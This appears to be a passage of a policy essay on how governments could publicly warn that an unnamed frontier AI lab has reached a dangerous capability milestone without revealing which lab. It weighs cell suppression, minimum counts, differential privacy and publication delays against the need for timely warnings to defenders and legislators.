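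Repeated publication can also reveal a hidden figure, because readers can combine the preliminary and final versions of a table if the agency hides different entries in each. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology suggests that agencies use the previous year's data to choose which entries to hide, then hide the same ones in each monthly or quarterly release.

Some agencies avoid the problem by redesigning the table. In 2005 the National Center for Education Statistics recommended altering the underlying records before making a table, for example by swapping details between records. Where staff had not done so, it prohibited cell suppression and told them to merge categories until every entry covered at least three cases. A body publishing reports from five labs would probably have to merge categories too, and might be left with a single number.

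### How well researchers have rebuilt hidden figures

The most thorough attempt to undo suppression is *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns* (Eckert, Fort and colleagues, 2020). County Business Patterns gives the number of people who work in each industry in each county. From 1975 to 2016 the Bureau hid 55 to 70 percent of the most detailed entries, though it gave a range for each, such as 0 to 19 workers. The paper filled in all of these hidden entries.

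They used the fact that county figures must add up to state figures, state figures to national ones, and figures for detailed industries to those for broader ones. A computer program looked for a complete set of figures that matched all these sums and stayed within the Bureau's ranges. Where many sets fitted, it chose the one closest to the middle of the ranges. Each year involved five to seven million figures and took about 20 minutes on a university computing cluster.

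One of their examples is Autauga County, Alabama, in 2010. The Bureau reported a total of 33 workers in farming, forestry and fishing, including 27 in forestry and logging. It hid the figure for support services, but that was the only other part of the sector in the county, so subtracting gives 6. The Bureau had also altered the published figures by up to 2 percent, so the true number could have been from about 5 to 7, but that range is still much narrower than 0 to 19.

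Few entries were as easy as that one. The program leaves an estimate at the midpoint of the Bureau's range unless the totals require a different value, and most of the estimates are at the midpoint. Eckert and colleagues warn that their estimates may not match the true numbers. From about 2003, their county figures have a correlation above 99.5 percent with an earlier reconstruction by other economists, but this is poor evidence of accuracy because both teams worked from the same published totals and ranges, and the comparison includes entries that the Bureau never hid.

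Carpenter, Van Sandt and Loveridge (2022) checked reconstructed datasets of this kind against the confidential records. When they used fairly broad categories, the statistical relationships they estimated from the reconstructed data were about 31 percent too weak for a single period and 50 percent too weak when they followed places over time. With more detailed categories, the results were not generally reliable, so suppression had evidently protected most of the detail.

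That is reassuring for a small business in Alabama but much less so for a frontier lab. The Census tables have millions of hidden entries, which are protected because many different combinations fit the same totals. A table about five labs would have only a handful, and readers would more often find that only one combination fits, as in Autauga. Labs would also start from better ranges than the Bureau's, since they know their own figures and a good deal about each other's.

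### Counting labs instead of adding amounts

Each lab adds 1 to a milestone's total if it has reached the milestone and 0 if it hasn't. The p-percent rule then amounts to a minimum count of three. If two labs have reached the milestone, nothing remains after subtracting the two largest contributions. If three have, the remainder is 1, which is as large as the contribution the rule is protecting.

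Statistical offices rarely apply even this minimum to counts of companies. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology explains that agencies generally do not treat such counts as sensitive, because so much about a business is already public. Everyone in a county may know that it has one flour mill, but the mill's owner wants to keep its sales secret. Until 2017, County Business Patterns therefore gave the number of business sites in every entry, even when it was one. A count of labs that have reached a milestone is more sensitive, because a lab's inclusion in the count is itself the secret.

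Suppose five labs report to the government every quarter, and the government publishes how many have reached a milestone unless the number is one or two.

| Quarter | Labs that have reached it | If the government hides 1 and 2 | If it also hides 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Fewer than 3 |
| 2 | 1 | Withheld | Fewer than 3 |
| 3 | 2 | Withheld | Fewer than 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

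In the second quarter, the published figure changes from 0 to "withheld". A reader who knows the rule can tell that one or two labs have reached the milestone, which the government meant to avoid announcing, and can start looking for them.

Hiding zeros as well solves this. The Census Bureau has done something similar in County Business Patterns since 2017, when it began dropping every entry with fewer than three business sites. Eckert and colleagues point out that users can no longer tell a hidden entry from an empty one. But a government that did this with milestones would give no warning while only one or two labs had the capability. A hospital or power company that has to prepare needs the warning most urgently in the second quarter, but it wouldn't get one until the fourth, or at all if no third lab reached the milestone.

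The minimum count also protects the labs poorly. The next table shows what readers could conclude from each count if they initially thought all five labs were equally likely to have reached the milestone.

| Published count | Outsider's probability for each lab | Estimate of each rival by a lab that has reached it | Estimate of each rival by a lab that hasn't | Minimum of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
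| 1 | 20% | 0% | 25% | Withhold |
| 2 | 40% | 25% | 50% | Withhold |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 75% | Publish |
| 4 | 80% | 75% | 100% | Publish |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | – | Publish |

The rule withholds counts of one and two, which reveal least about any particular lab, and publishes the three higher counts, which reveal most. The 50 percent ceiling described earlier would do the reverse. The minimum of three made sense for computing power because readers already knew who the contributors were, and having more of them made each one's amount harder to work out. When the secret is whether a lab contributed at all, a higher count makes it more likely that any given lab did.

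There is still a case for withholding a count of one. A lab that alone has a capability has a lead to protect, so it might object more to a 20 percent suspicion that it is the only one than to a 60 percent suspicion that it is one of three. And if readers already strongly suspect one lab, a count of one does not dilute that suspicion, although the table implies that it would.

If a published count includes every lab, readers know that each one reached the milestone, however many labs there are. For the same reason, the Social Security Administration's rules prohibited any table in which an entry equalled the total of its row or column. In one example, a county has only two people receiving benefits, and both get $40 to $59 a month. Anybody who knows that a neighbour is one of them also knows roughly what the neighbour receives.

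The government could fix this by publishing a count only when at least three labs have reached the milestone and at least three haven't. This would also keep the labs that are behind from standing out, which matters to a company trying to raise money. But the rule requires at least six labs, so the government could never publish a count for the five that have American testing agreements. With nine labs, it could publish any count from three to six.

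Changes between releases make a lab even easier to identify. If the count rises from three in one quarter to four in the next, readers know that one more lab reached the milestone in that time, or at least reported it then, and they can search that quarter's news for the most likely candidate. To prevent this, the government would have to wait until three more labs had reported the milestone before updating the count. Even with nine labs, it could publish only twice, at three and at six.

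A minimum count is more useful for the details around a milestone than for the milestone itself. Suppose the government announces that one lab has reached a cyber milestone and adds a table showing how many such labs use the model internally, how many have had a security breach and how many plan a release. Readers who have guessed the lab would learn something new about it from every figure in the table. If the government applied the minimum to the table but not to the announcement, it could give the warning without also revealing confidential details about whichever company readers suspect.

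### Minerals with one or two producers

The annual USGS *Mineral Commodity Summaries* cover more than 90 minerals and materials, some of which only one or two American companies produce. *Survey Methods for Nonfuel Minerals* (Busse, 2016) explains that when a state has two significant producers of a mineral, USGS prints a "W" in the table instead of the state total, because either producer could use the total to readily estimate the other's output.

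An agency can report a trend without publishing the figures. In its announcement of the 2026 summaries, USGS said that American lithium production had risen but withheld the amount as proprietary. Even the direction of change can reveal something about a company. If there were two producers and one had cut its output, it would know that the other had expanded. World totals can also reveal a withheld figure. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) puts lithium production outside the United States at 6,100 tons in 1994. If the agency had also published a total that included the United States, readers could have calculated the American figure by subtraction.

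The "W" doesn't reveal who the producers are, because that is already public. For example, the 2026 USGS filing, which lists some of the companies USGS consulted about its forms, includes Albemarle's lithium operation at Silver Peak, Nevada. But a "W" beside a capability milestone would reveal that there was something to withhold, which nobody outside the lab and the government would otherwise know.

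USGS does publish figures for one or two companies if they all agree. *Proprietary Data*, a USGS brochure for the companies it surveys, explains that the survey forms include a yes-or-no question about releasing the data, and that every company behind such a figure must answer yes. Most companies allow USGS to use their data only in totals. USGS has good reason to respect this because reporting is voluntary, according to its *Minerals Data Collection*.

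A government could put the same question on the form that labs use to report a capability. Some labs might well say yes, since Anthropic chose to announce Mythos itself. But one lab's consent could help readers identify another. If two labs had reached a milestone and only one agreed to be named, the government could name that lab but could not say that two had reached it, or readers would start looking for the other. And if a lab was known for always agreeing, readers would rule it out whenever the government described an unnamed developer. A government can avoid these inferences by never asking. According to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, the Census of Agriculture did not accept consent from farms as a reason to publish.

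Companies also publish a good deal about themselves. The USGS survey of molybdenum, a metal used in steel, for December 2025 uses production figures that the mining company Freeport-McMoRan had already published, which the agency adjusted to estimate monthly output. If a mineral had three producers and one published its output, each of the other two could subtract that figure and its own from the national total to learn the other's output. The total would meet the minimum count but protect those two no better than a total from two companies.

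The same thing can happen to a count of labs. Suppose the government reports that three of five labs have reached a milestone, and two of them have already said so in their own publications. Readers then have to find only one lab among the remaining three. To keep a real minimum of three, the publishing body would have to leave labs that had already announced the milestone out of the count. Even then, the protection could shrink later, because each lab that announced the milestone after the count was published would leave fewer candidates for the others.

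## Adding random noise to counts

A publishing body could change a small count at random instead of withholding it, so that a published 1 might really be 0 or 2. Statisticians call this adding noise. The U.S. Census Bureau did it for decades, until the Commerce Department banned the practice in June 2026. The mathematics behind it is still the most exact account of what a published count reveals about one contributor.

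### How differential privacy limits what readers learn

Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proposed a way to measure the extra risk that people run by letting a database include them. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, state it as a condition on any randomized procedure K that turns a dataset into a publication:

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

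Here D₁ and D₂ are any two datasets that differ by one contributor, S is any set of results K could produce, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the publisher chooses. For a milestone, the dataset is the list of labs that have reached it, so D₁ and D₂ differ by one lab.

The condition caps the likelihood ratio of anything the government publishes. If ε is 1, no result can be more than 2.7 times as probable when lab A is on the list as when it isn't, or vice versa. A reader who gave A a 10 percent chance of being on the list (odds of 1 to 9) could then raise that estimate to at most 23 percent (odds of 2.7 to 9). The maximum would be 11 percent with ε at 0.1 and 69 percent with ε at 3.

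The cap holds even against a reader who already knows which other labs have reached the milestone. A reader without that knowledge can sometimes learn more from the count. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove in *Pufferfish* that differential privacy guarantees the cap for every reader only if the contributors' data are independent of each other. Frontier labs hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, so their progress is not independent. If A and B always reached milestones together, both would join the list at once, and the cap on a reader's odds for A would rise from 2.7 to its square, 7.4.

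### False alarms and missed milestones

A common way to meet the standard is to add Laplace noise to the count, a random number that is equally likely to be positive or negative and has probability density (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|) at the value x. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1. An error of 1.4 is negligible in a count of 10,000 townspeople but a serious problem for a government that is counting five labs and mostly wants to know whether the answer is 0 or 1.

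Suppose the government announces a milestone whenever the noisy count is above one half. If no lab has reached the milestone, the government still announces it when the noise exceeds 0.5, which has probability ½e^(−ε/2). That is 30 percent when ε is 1 and 11 percent when ε is 3. If exactly one lab has reached it, the government fails to announce it with the same probability, because noise below −0.5 is equally likely.

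| ε | Largest likelihood ratio | Highest a 10% suspicion can rise | False alarms, Laplace noise | False alarms, best possible noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 15% | 39% | 38% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% | 18% | 12% |
| 3 | 20 | 69% | 11% | 5% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% | 4% | 0.7% |

Laplace noise loses some accuracy because it produces fractions, while the number of labs is always whole. Kifer and Machanavajjhala use a whole-number version, two-sided geometric noise, for counts. If the government announces a milestone whenever the noisy count is 1 or more, this noise lowers the false alarm rate to 1/(1 + e^ε), as shown in the last column. No other procedure with equal rates of false alarms and misses can do better.

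That floor follows from the definition of differential privacy. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, prove that the definition is equivalent to a limit on how well anyone can tell two neighbouring datasets apart. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) writes the limit in terms of the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) of any test:

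TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR)

The government's announcement amounts to such a test. Suppose officials want to catch 90 percent of the milestones that a single lab reaches, and to raise a false alarm in only 5 percent of the quarters when no lab has reached one. The upper line then requires 0.90 ≤ e^ε × 0.05, so e^ε must be at least 18. The lower line requires 0.95 ≤ e^ε × 0.10, which 18 satisfies. Therefore ε must be at least ln 18, or about 2.9. Better-designed noise would not lower this minimum, because the limit covers every procedure that meets the definition, as *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out in its analysis of the 2020 census. A ratio of 18 could raise a reader's estimate of the probability that the lab reached a milestone from 10 percent to 67 percent, so the lab would have little protection.

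Even those error rates would produce many false announcements, because most quarters have no milestone. If labs reached a milestone in 10 of 100 quarters, the government would correctly announce 9 of them and announce four or five that never happened. About a third of its announcements would be false. With Laplace noise and ε at 1, about 80 percent would be false.

Regular publication makes the trade-off worse. If the government draws new noise for each release, readers can average it away, and Kairouz and colleagues explain that in the worst case the ε values of separate releases add up. Four quarterly announcements at ε = 3 would then total 12 over the year, which allows a likelihood ratio of about 163,000. To keep the year's total at 3, the government would have to use ε = 0.75 each quarter, and its false-alarm rate with Laplace noise would be 34 percent.

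Adding noise doesn't work well for averages either, such as the average share of research budgets that five labs spend on computing. Each lab could in principle report anything from 0 to 100 percent, so one lab can shift the average by up to 20 points. Laplace noise large enough to hide such a shift at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 28 points, which would obscure the 6-point rise in the earlier example.

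### Publishing warnings that may be false

A government that used noise in this way would sometimes warn of an ability that no AI system had. The practice need not be dishonest, because the government could publish its error rates in advance. But a hospital that spent money responding to a false warning would probably take the next one less seriously.

The misses would be harder to defend than the false alarms. An official who knew that a model could attack power stations would have to stay silent because a random number came out low. Most officials would speak anyway, which would break the guarantee. If the government never missed a milestone, TPR would be 1 and, by the lower inequality, FPR would also have to be 1, so the government would have to announce a milestone every quarter whether or not any lab had reached one.

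The US Department of Commerce now prohibits adding noise even to ordinary statistics. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), took effect on 4 June and covers everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The two agencies must prefer "coarsening", which means rounding, grouping or giving ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. A department spokesperson said that "indiscriminate use" of noise had undermined confidence but did not answer a request for examples, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

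The order covers only those two agencies, so it would not bind CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. But it also declares any use of noise inconsistent with the department's policies, and both House bills on AI incidents would send the labs' reports to Commerce. Since the department rejects small errors in population figures, it seems unlikely to approve announcements of milestones that never happened.

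Many statisticians think the ban is a mistake. John Abowd, a former chief scientist of the Census Bureau, told NPR (via Michigan Public) that coarsening is certain to reduce detail drastically. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, complained in September that the order had indefinitely delayed new estimates from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's main yearly survey of households. These are good arguments for adding noise to neighbourhood statistics, where a slightly wrong number is often more useful than none, but they don't apply to a yes-or-no warning, which is either right or completely wrong. Even when the Bureau used noise in 2020, it added none to the state totals that determine each state's seats in Congress.

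Coarsening suits milestones much better, because a government that rounds a test score hides a detail without publishing anything false.

### Hiding which lab it was

Differential privacy hides whether a given lab has reached the milestone. When only one lab has, hiding this is nearly the same as hiding that any lab has, which is what the public is supposed to learn. The noise can therefore protect the lab only by making the warning unreliable. An anonymized disclosure should hide only which lab reached the milestone, while still telling readers that one has.

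Kifer and Machanavajjhala designed Pufferfish, a generalization of differential privacy, so that a publisher could specify this kind of aim. The publisher lists the possible secrets, then chooses the pairs of secrets that readers must not be able to tell apart. It also specifies the readers it wants to guard against, describing each one's beliefs as a probability distribution θ. A procedure M meets the standard if, for every possible result ω, every chosen pair sᵢ and sⱼ, and every θ that gives both secrets some probability,

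P(M = ω | sᵢ, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(M = ω | sⱼ, θ)

and the same holds with sᵢ and sⱼ exchanged. If a reader thinks beforehand that sᵢ is twice as likely as sⱼ, then afterwards they can think it at most 2e^ε times as likely, and at least 2e^(−ε) times.

The choice of pairs determines what stays hidden. In one of Kifer and Machanavajjhala's examples, the publisher pairs "Bob has cancer" with "Bob has AIDS" but does not pair "Bob is healthy" with "Bob is not healthy". Readers may then learn that Bob is ill, but not which of the two diseases he has. A body publishing milestones would pair "lab A reached it" with "lab B reached it" for every two labs. It would leave out any pair containing "no lab has reached it", because it wants readers to know that one has.

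If exactly one lab has reached the milestone and the government always reports this with the sentence "An AI developer has reached the milestone," the probability of that sentence is 1 whether the lab is A or B. The likelihood ratio between any two labs is therefore 1, and ε is 0, the best possible score, without any added noise. In the four-lab example, if the outside reader initially thought the milestone was 25 percent likely to have been reached, the announcement raises the probability for A from 10 to 40 percent and for B from 7.5 to 30 percent, but A is still four-thirds as likely as B.

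The same sentence offers no protection by the standard of differential privacy, which limits how many times more likely a sentence can become when one lab's status changes. The government would publish the sentence with probability 1 if A has reached the milestone and 0 if no lab has, so no such limit can hold.

| What the government publishes | ε for whether A reached it | ε for which lab reached it | False alarms |
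|---|---|---|---|
| Bare sentence, always true | No finite value | 0 | None |
| Bare sentence, based on a Laplace-noised count | 3 | 0 | 11% |
| True sentence with a detail three times likelier for one lab | No finite value | At least 1.1 | None |
| True sentence with the lab's name | No finite value | No finite value | None |

Adding noise doesn't help hide which lab reached the milestone. An announcement with no other details doesn't change the labs' relative odds, so a reader who identifies lab A must be relying on prior beliefs or on a detail the government added, such as a field, a benchmark or a date.

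The score of 0 also requires the government to be equally likely to announce the milestone whichever lab reached it. Suppose government testers would discover the milestone 90 percent of the time if A had reached it, but only 30 percent of the time if B had, because B gives them less access. An announcement is then three times as probable if the lab is A, even though the wording is identical. Silence is seven times as probable if the lab is B (70 percent against 10). The standard covers every possible result, including silence, so ε is ln 7, or about 1.9. A minister who held back announcements that might embarrass a favoured company would create the same kind of clue.

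A publisher can plan for how much protection each added detail uses up. A detail that favours one lab by 3 to 1 uses an ε of at least 1.1, and the ε values of independent details add up. In the example, the outside reader puts A at 40 percent after the bare sentence, so all the details together can favour A by at most 1.5 to 1, an ε of 0.4, if A is to stay at or below the 50 percent ceiling. For a leading lab with probability p, the largest ratio allowed under that ceiling is (1 − p)/p. Lab B knows that it isn't responsible, so it already puts A at 57 percent, which is above the ceiling before the government adds any details.

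Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn that a publisher who leaves out a plausible kind of reader will get a poor guarantee. This hardly matters for the bare sentence, which is equally probable for every lab whatever the reader believes. It matters a lot for details, because the name of a benchmark might mean nothing to the general public but identify D to someone who used to work there.

### What readers already know

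In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a more ambitious goal, that a publication should reveal nothing about an individual that people could not have learned without it. Dwork showed that no useful publication can guarantee this. Dwork and Naor illustrate the problem with the height of Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose people's exact heights are secret, but a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out Gross's height, even if Gross isn't in it.

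Their general proof treats the useful part of a publication as the key to a code. In a small version with two labs, a reader starts out thinking that the lab is equally likely to be A or B, that the milestone is equally likely to be in cyber or biology, and that the lab's identity has nothing to do with the field. Someone with inside knowledge then tells the reader, "If it's cyber, it's A, and if it's biology, it's B." This hint alone leaves the reader at 50 percent for each lab, and so would the government's announcement alone. But when the government announces a cyber milestone, a reader who has the hint knows it was A.

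Dwork and Naor's proof does the same with longer secrets, and it still works when the publisher adds noise. They build the hint so that a reader can decode it using a publication that is only approximately right. They write that "the obstacle is usefulness itself", because a publisher could block every such hint by releasing nothing useful.

They accept that their attacker is arguably contrived, since people rarely receive hints tailored to a particular database. Frontier labs are more exposed to such hints. An employee who tells a friend "if the government ever announces something about cyber, it'll be us" has given one without revealing whether the lab has reached the milestone.

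In response to this result, Dwork and Naor ask only that one person's presence in the data make little difference to what gets published, not that readers learn nothing harmful. This weaker requirement is called differential privacy. It works for a survey, whose results are much the same whether or not Gross takes part. But if only one lab has reached a milestone, removing that lab leaves nothing to announce. The publishing body can still make a relative promise, but it has to be about which lab reached the milestone. It can promise that its statement will not make lab A more likely compared with lab B.

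That promise does little to protect a lab that readers already expect to be first. Suppose readers are 90 percent sure that the first lab to reach a certain cyber milestone will be A, and think it 25 percent likely that any lab has reached it yet. Announcing only that some lab has reached it raises the probability that A has from 22.5 percent to 90 percent. Readers' general belief about A plays the same role as the remark about Lithuanian women. The government has kept its promise exactly, with an ε of 0, and has no details left to remove. If C was the first, readers will be just as confident that it was A.

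A would be protected only if readers doubted the announcement. A accounts for nine-tenths of the probability that any lab reached the milestone, so readers would have to put that probability at 56 percent or less to think A's chance was no better than even. The government would need a system in which about 44 percent of announcements were false. With the best possible noise and equal error rates, ε would be about 1.3. The system would then announce a milestone 21 percent of the time when no lab had reached it, and fail to announce one 21 percent of the time when a lab had.

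When readers are this sure of one lab, announcing that some lab has reached the milestone reveals almost as much as naming A. A government can then warn the public and accept that most people will think of A, or keep A hidden by saying nothing. It could also wait until a second lab becomes plausible, but people who need to prepare would get the warning later.

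## Delaying publication

The date of a statement can point to a lab even if the statement names no lab and gives no details. Readers often know roughly when each frontier lab finished training its newest model or let its staff start using it, and they will suspect a lab if the statement appears soon after one of its dates. Security researchers call this a timing attack. A publishing body can defend against it by adding timing noise, which is a delay between an event and its publication, but readers then get the warning later.

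### How a date identifies a lab

Suppose only lab A or lab B could have reached a milestone. Lab A's staff began using a new model on 1 March, and lab B's staff began using one on 1 May. If the government announces the milestone on 10 April, readers can rule out B. If it announces the milestone on 10 May, either lab could be responsible, unless readers know that the government always publishes within two weeks, which would rule out A.

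Readers may learn the dates that link a milestone to a lab only after the milestone is published. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for the model disclosed that staff had been using an early version since 24 February. If the government had announced a major cyber milestone in mid-March, few outsiders would have had a date to compare it with at the time, but three weeks later they would have had one that fitted. A publishing body therefore has to allow for dates that labs and reporters have not yet disclosed.

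Timing attacks are less reliable now that labs release models so often that many dates fit several labs. According to release dates collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI released three of its strongest models between February and June 2026 and Anthropic released four. Timing attacks are also less reliable because a lab can reach a milestone without a new model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. A reader who knew when Anthropic first used the model would have had the wrong date for that result.

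Delay achieves nothing if the statement gives the date of the milestone, as when a government waits six months and then writes "in March 2026." Any date in the text has to be at least as vague as the one readers could infer from the day of publication.

### Fixed delays, random delays and batches

With a fixed delay, the government publishes every milestone a set time after the lab reports it, for example six months. Readers who know the delay can subtract it to find the reporting date. Keeping the length secret helps only until somebody identifies the lab behind one milestone and works out how long the government waited. A fixed delay therefore does little to hide the lab, but it can give defenders time to patch their systems before attackers learn of the milestone.

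With a random delay, officials draw a new waiting time for each milestone, so readers can't subtract it from the publication date to work out when the report came in. With batching, the government publishes on fixed dates everything it has received since the previous date. Readers then learn only which period the report came in, as with the electricity regulators' monthly batches of penalties.

Both methods can hide a lab's date, and a simple example shows their drawbacks. In it, exactly one of two labs, A and B, has reached the milestone. Readers know that A would have reached it at month 0 and B at month G. They also know how the government chooses its delays, and the statement contains no other clues.

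Suppose the random delay is equally likely to be any length from 0 to T months, where T is at least G. If A is responsible, the statement appears between month 0 and month T. If B is responsible, it appears between month G and month G + T.

- Before month G, only A can be responsible. If it is A, the statement appears this early with probability G/T.
- After month T, only B can be responsible. If it is B, the statement appears this late with probability G/T.
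- Between months G and T, every date is equally probable for both labs, so readers learn nothing from it.

Whichever lab is responsible, timing rules out the wrong one with probability G/T.

Batching at an interval of T months gives the same answer. Readers can tell the labs apart only if a publication date falls between the two labs' dates, and the chance of this is also G/T if the schedule has nothing to do with the labs' plans. The average wait is T/2 in both cases. If the government accepts a risk r that timing rules out the wrong lab, then T = G/r and

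mean delay = T/2 = G/(2r)

Halving the risk therefore doubles the delay. The table applies the formula to labs whose dates are two months apart.

| Longest delay, or interval between batches | Risk that timing rules out the wrong lab | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% | 1.5 months |
| 4 months | 50% | 2 months |
| 6 months | 33% | 3 months |
| 12 months | 17% | 6 months |
| 20 months | 10% | 10 months |

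These figures overstate the danger if readers know the labs' dates only to within a few weeks. But if the government publishes often, the total risk is higher than these figures. At a risk of 10 percent per milestone, the chance that timing exposes at least one lab over five milestones is 41 percent.

The formula doesn't give the minimum delay either. A government that knew the gap was exactly two months could toss a coin to decide whether to publish at once or two months later. That would keep the risk at 50 percent with a mean delay of only one month. But if the gap was really nine weeks, each possible publication date would fit only one lab.

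With more labs, the risk of being identified is less even. If four labs have dates at months 0, 2, 4 and 6, and T is 20 months, timing rules out at least one lab 30 percent of the time. It can single out only the earliest or the latest lab, with a 10 percent chance for each if it is responsible. The middle two always share suspicion with at least one other lab. The risk matters most to the earliest lab because it has a lead to protect.

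Since the two methods delay publication equally on average, the choice depends on how people would behave. A lab can exploit a published schedule by reporting just after a publication date, although a legal requirement to report within a few days would limit this. With random delays, outsiders could not tell whether chance or a minister had held back an awkward announcement until after an election. They can easily check whether a government has kept to a schedule, which is a good reason to prefer batching.

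### How quickly a warning loses its value

One way to estimate the downside of a delay is to ask how far AI progresses while the government waits. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, on which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these horizons double about every 3.6 months.

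Over a delay of d months, the horizon therefore grows by a factor of 2^(d/3.6), or about 1.5 over two months and 6.9 over ten. The best public models in November had a horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. On this trend, it would reach about 40 hours (a normal working week) after two months and 185 hours (more than a month of full-time work) after ten. If a government insisted on a 10 percent risk, the typical frontier model would be far beyond what its warning described by the time it published the warning.

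A 6.9-fold increase in task length may not mean a 6.9-fold increase in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's leading models can complete tasks well over 30 minutes long, so recent doublings are probably more comparable with each other than the early ones were.

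The doubling time looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons were quite uncertain, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A 10 percent change in either direction would put growth over ten months between 5.8-fold and 8.5-fold. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the trend.

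Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI does at work. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap doesn't affect how outdated a milestone becomes during a delay, which depends only on the rate of growth. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, a milestone defined by real work would become outdated more slowly than one defined by a benchmark.

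For cyber milestones, the UK figures are more relevant. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would increase 4.4-fold in ten months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

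Many organizations care less about growth at the frontier than about when attackers will get the same ability. Attackers may get it from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run without the maker's safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one with similar ability a "preparation time" for defenders. AISI put this gap at 4 to 7 months for two models released in the spring of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October, gave a later estimate of 6 to 7 months.

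Other measurements vary more. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general capability since January 2026, while *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. AISI cautions that its result does not predict how soon open models will match a jump as large as Mythos. A reasonable planning figure is six months plus the weeks the lab uses a model internally before release.

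A warning that arrives after those six months is of little use for preparation. With a random delay of up to 20 months, 70 percent of warnings would arrive that late. The share would fall to half with a maximum delay of 12 months, and to zero with a maximum of 6 months.

### Who needs the warning, and how soon

Defenders need news of a capability milestone soonest. When Anthropic announced Mythos, more than 99 percent of the software flaws the model had found were still unpatched, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. University of Maryland CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic gave selected technology companies early access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws before rivals produced a similar model. The effect became visible in June, when 21 large organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious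 flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Even companies with early access evidently needed months. Everyone else has to install the resulting fixes, which has also become more urgent. In October Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. A hospital that updates its computers every quarter has good reason to start updating more often as soon as it learns that such models exist.

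The government can give some of these people the news without publishing it. O'Brien and colleagues propose an early-warning scheme in which a working group of agencies, led by one of them, would handle each type of risk. Delaying the public statement would then do little harm to anyone in the group. The option to delay would be especially valuable in biology, where countermeasures take longer to develop than a software patch.

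Private warnings cannot reach every hospital, water company and small business, and a leak becomes more likely as more people receive them. Recipients also know the date of the warning, so a security manager who gets one on 10 April can rule out lab B, however long the government waits to publish.

Legislators can tolerate a somewhat longer delay, because passing a law usually takes much more than two months. Ten months would be harder to tolerate, since it is nearly half of a two-year Congress. A private briefing for congressional leaders, like the one in the AI Incident Reporting Act, would inform a few legislators sooner, but they could not hold a public hearing about something they had to keep secret.

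Most people have no software to patch when a lab reaches a milestone, so they mainly need the news in time to influence decisions, for instance before an election or while their employer is deciding which jobs to automate. Forecasters care more about getting an accurate date than about getting it soon, so the government could give it to them years later, when it no longer matters who was first.

A mean delay of about two months would therefore suit legislators and most of the public. It would suit defenders only if the most important of them had already heard about the milestone privately. But the delay would give limited protection to the lab's identity, because in the two-lab example the timing would still reveal the lab in half of cases.

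### Waiting for a second lab

The government could wait until a second lab has reached the milestone, rather than for a set time, and then announce that at least two have. This protects the first lab's lead until another lab catches up. It also makes leaks less damaging, because if a reporter later proves that a particular lab has the capability, readers still won't know whether that lab had it first.

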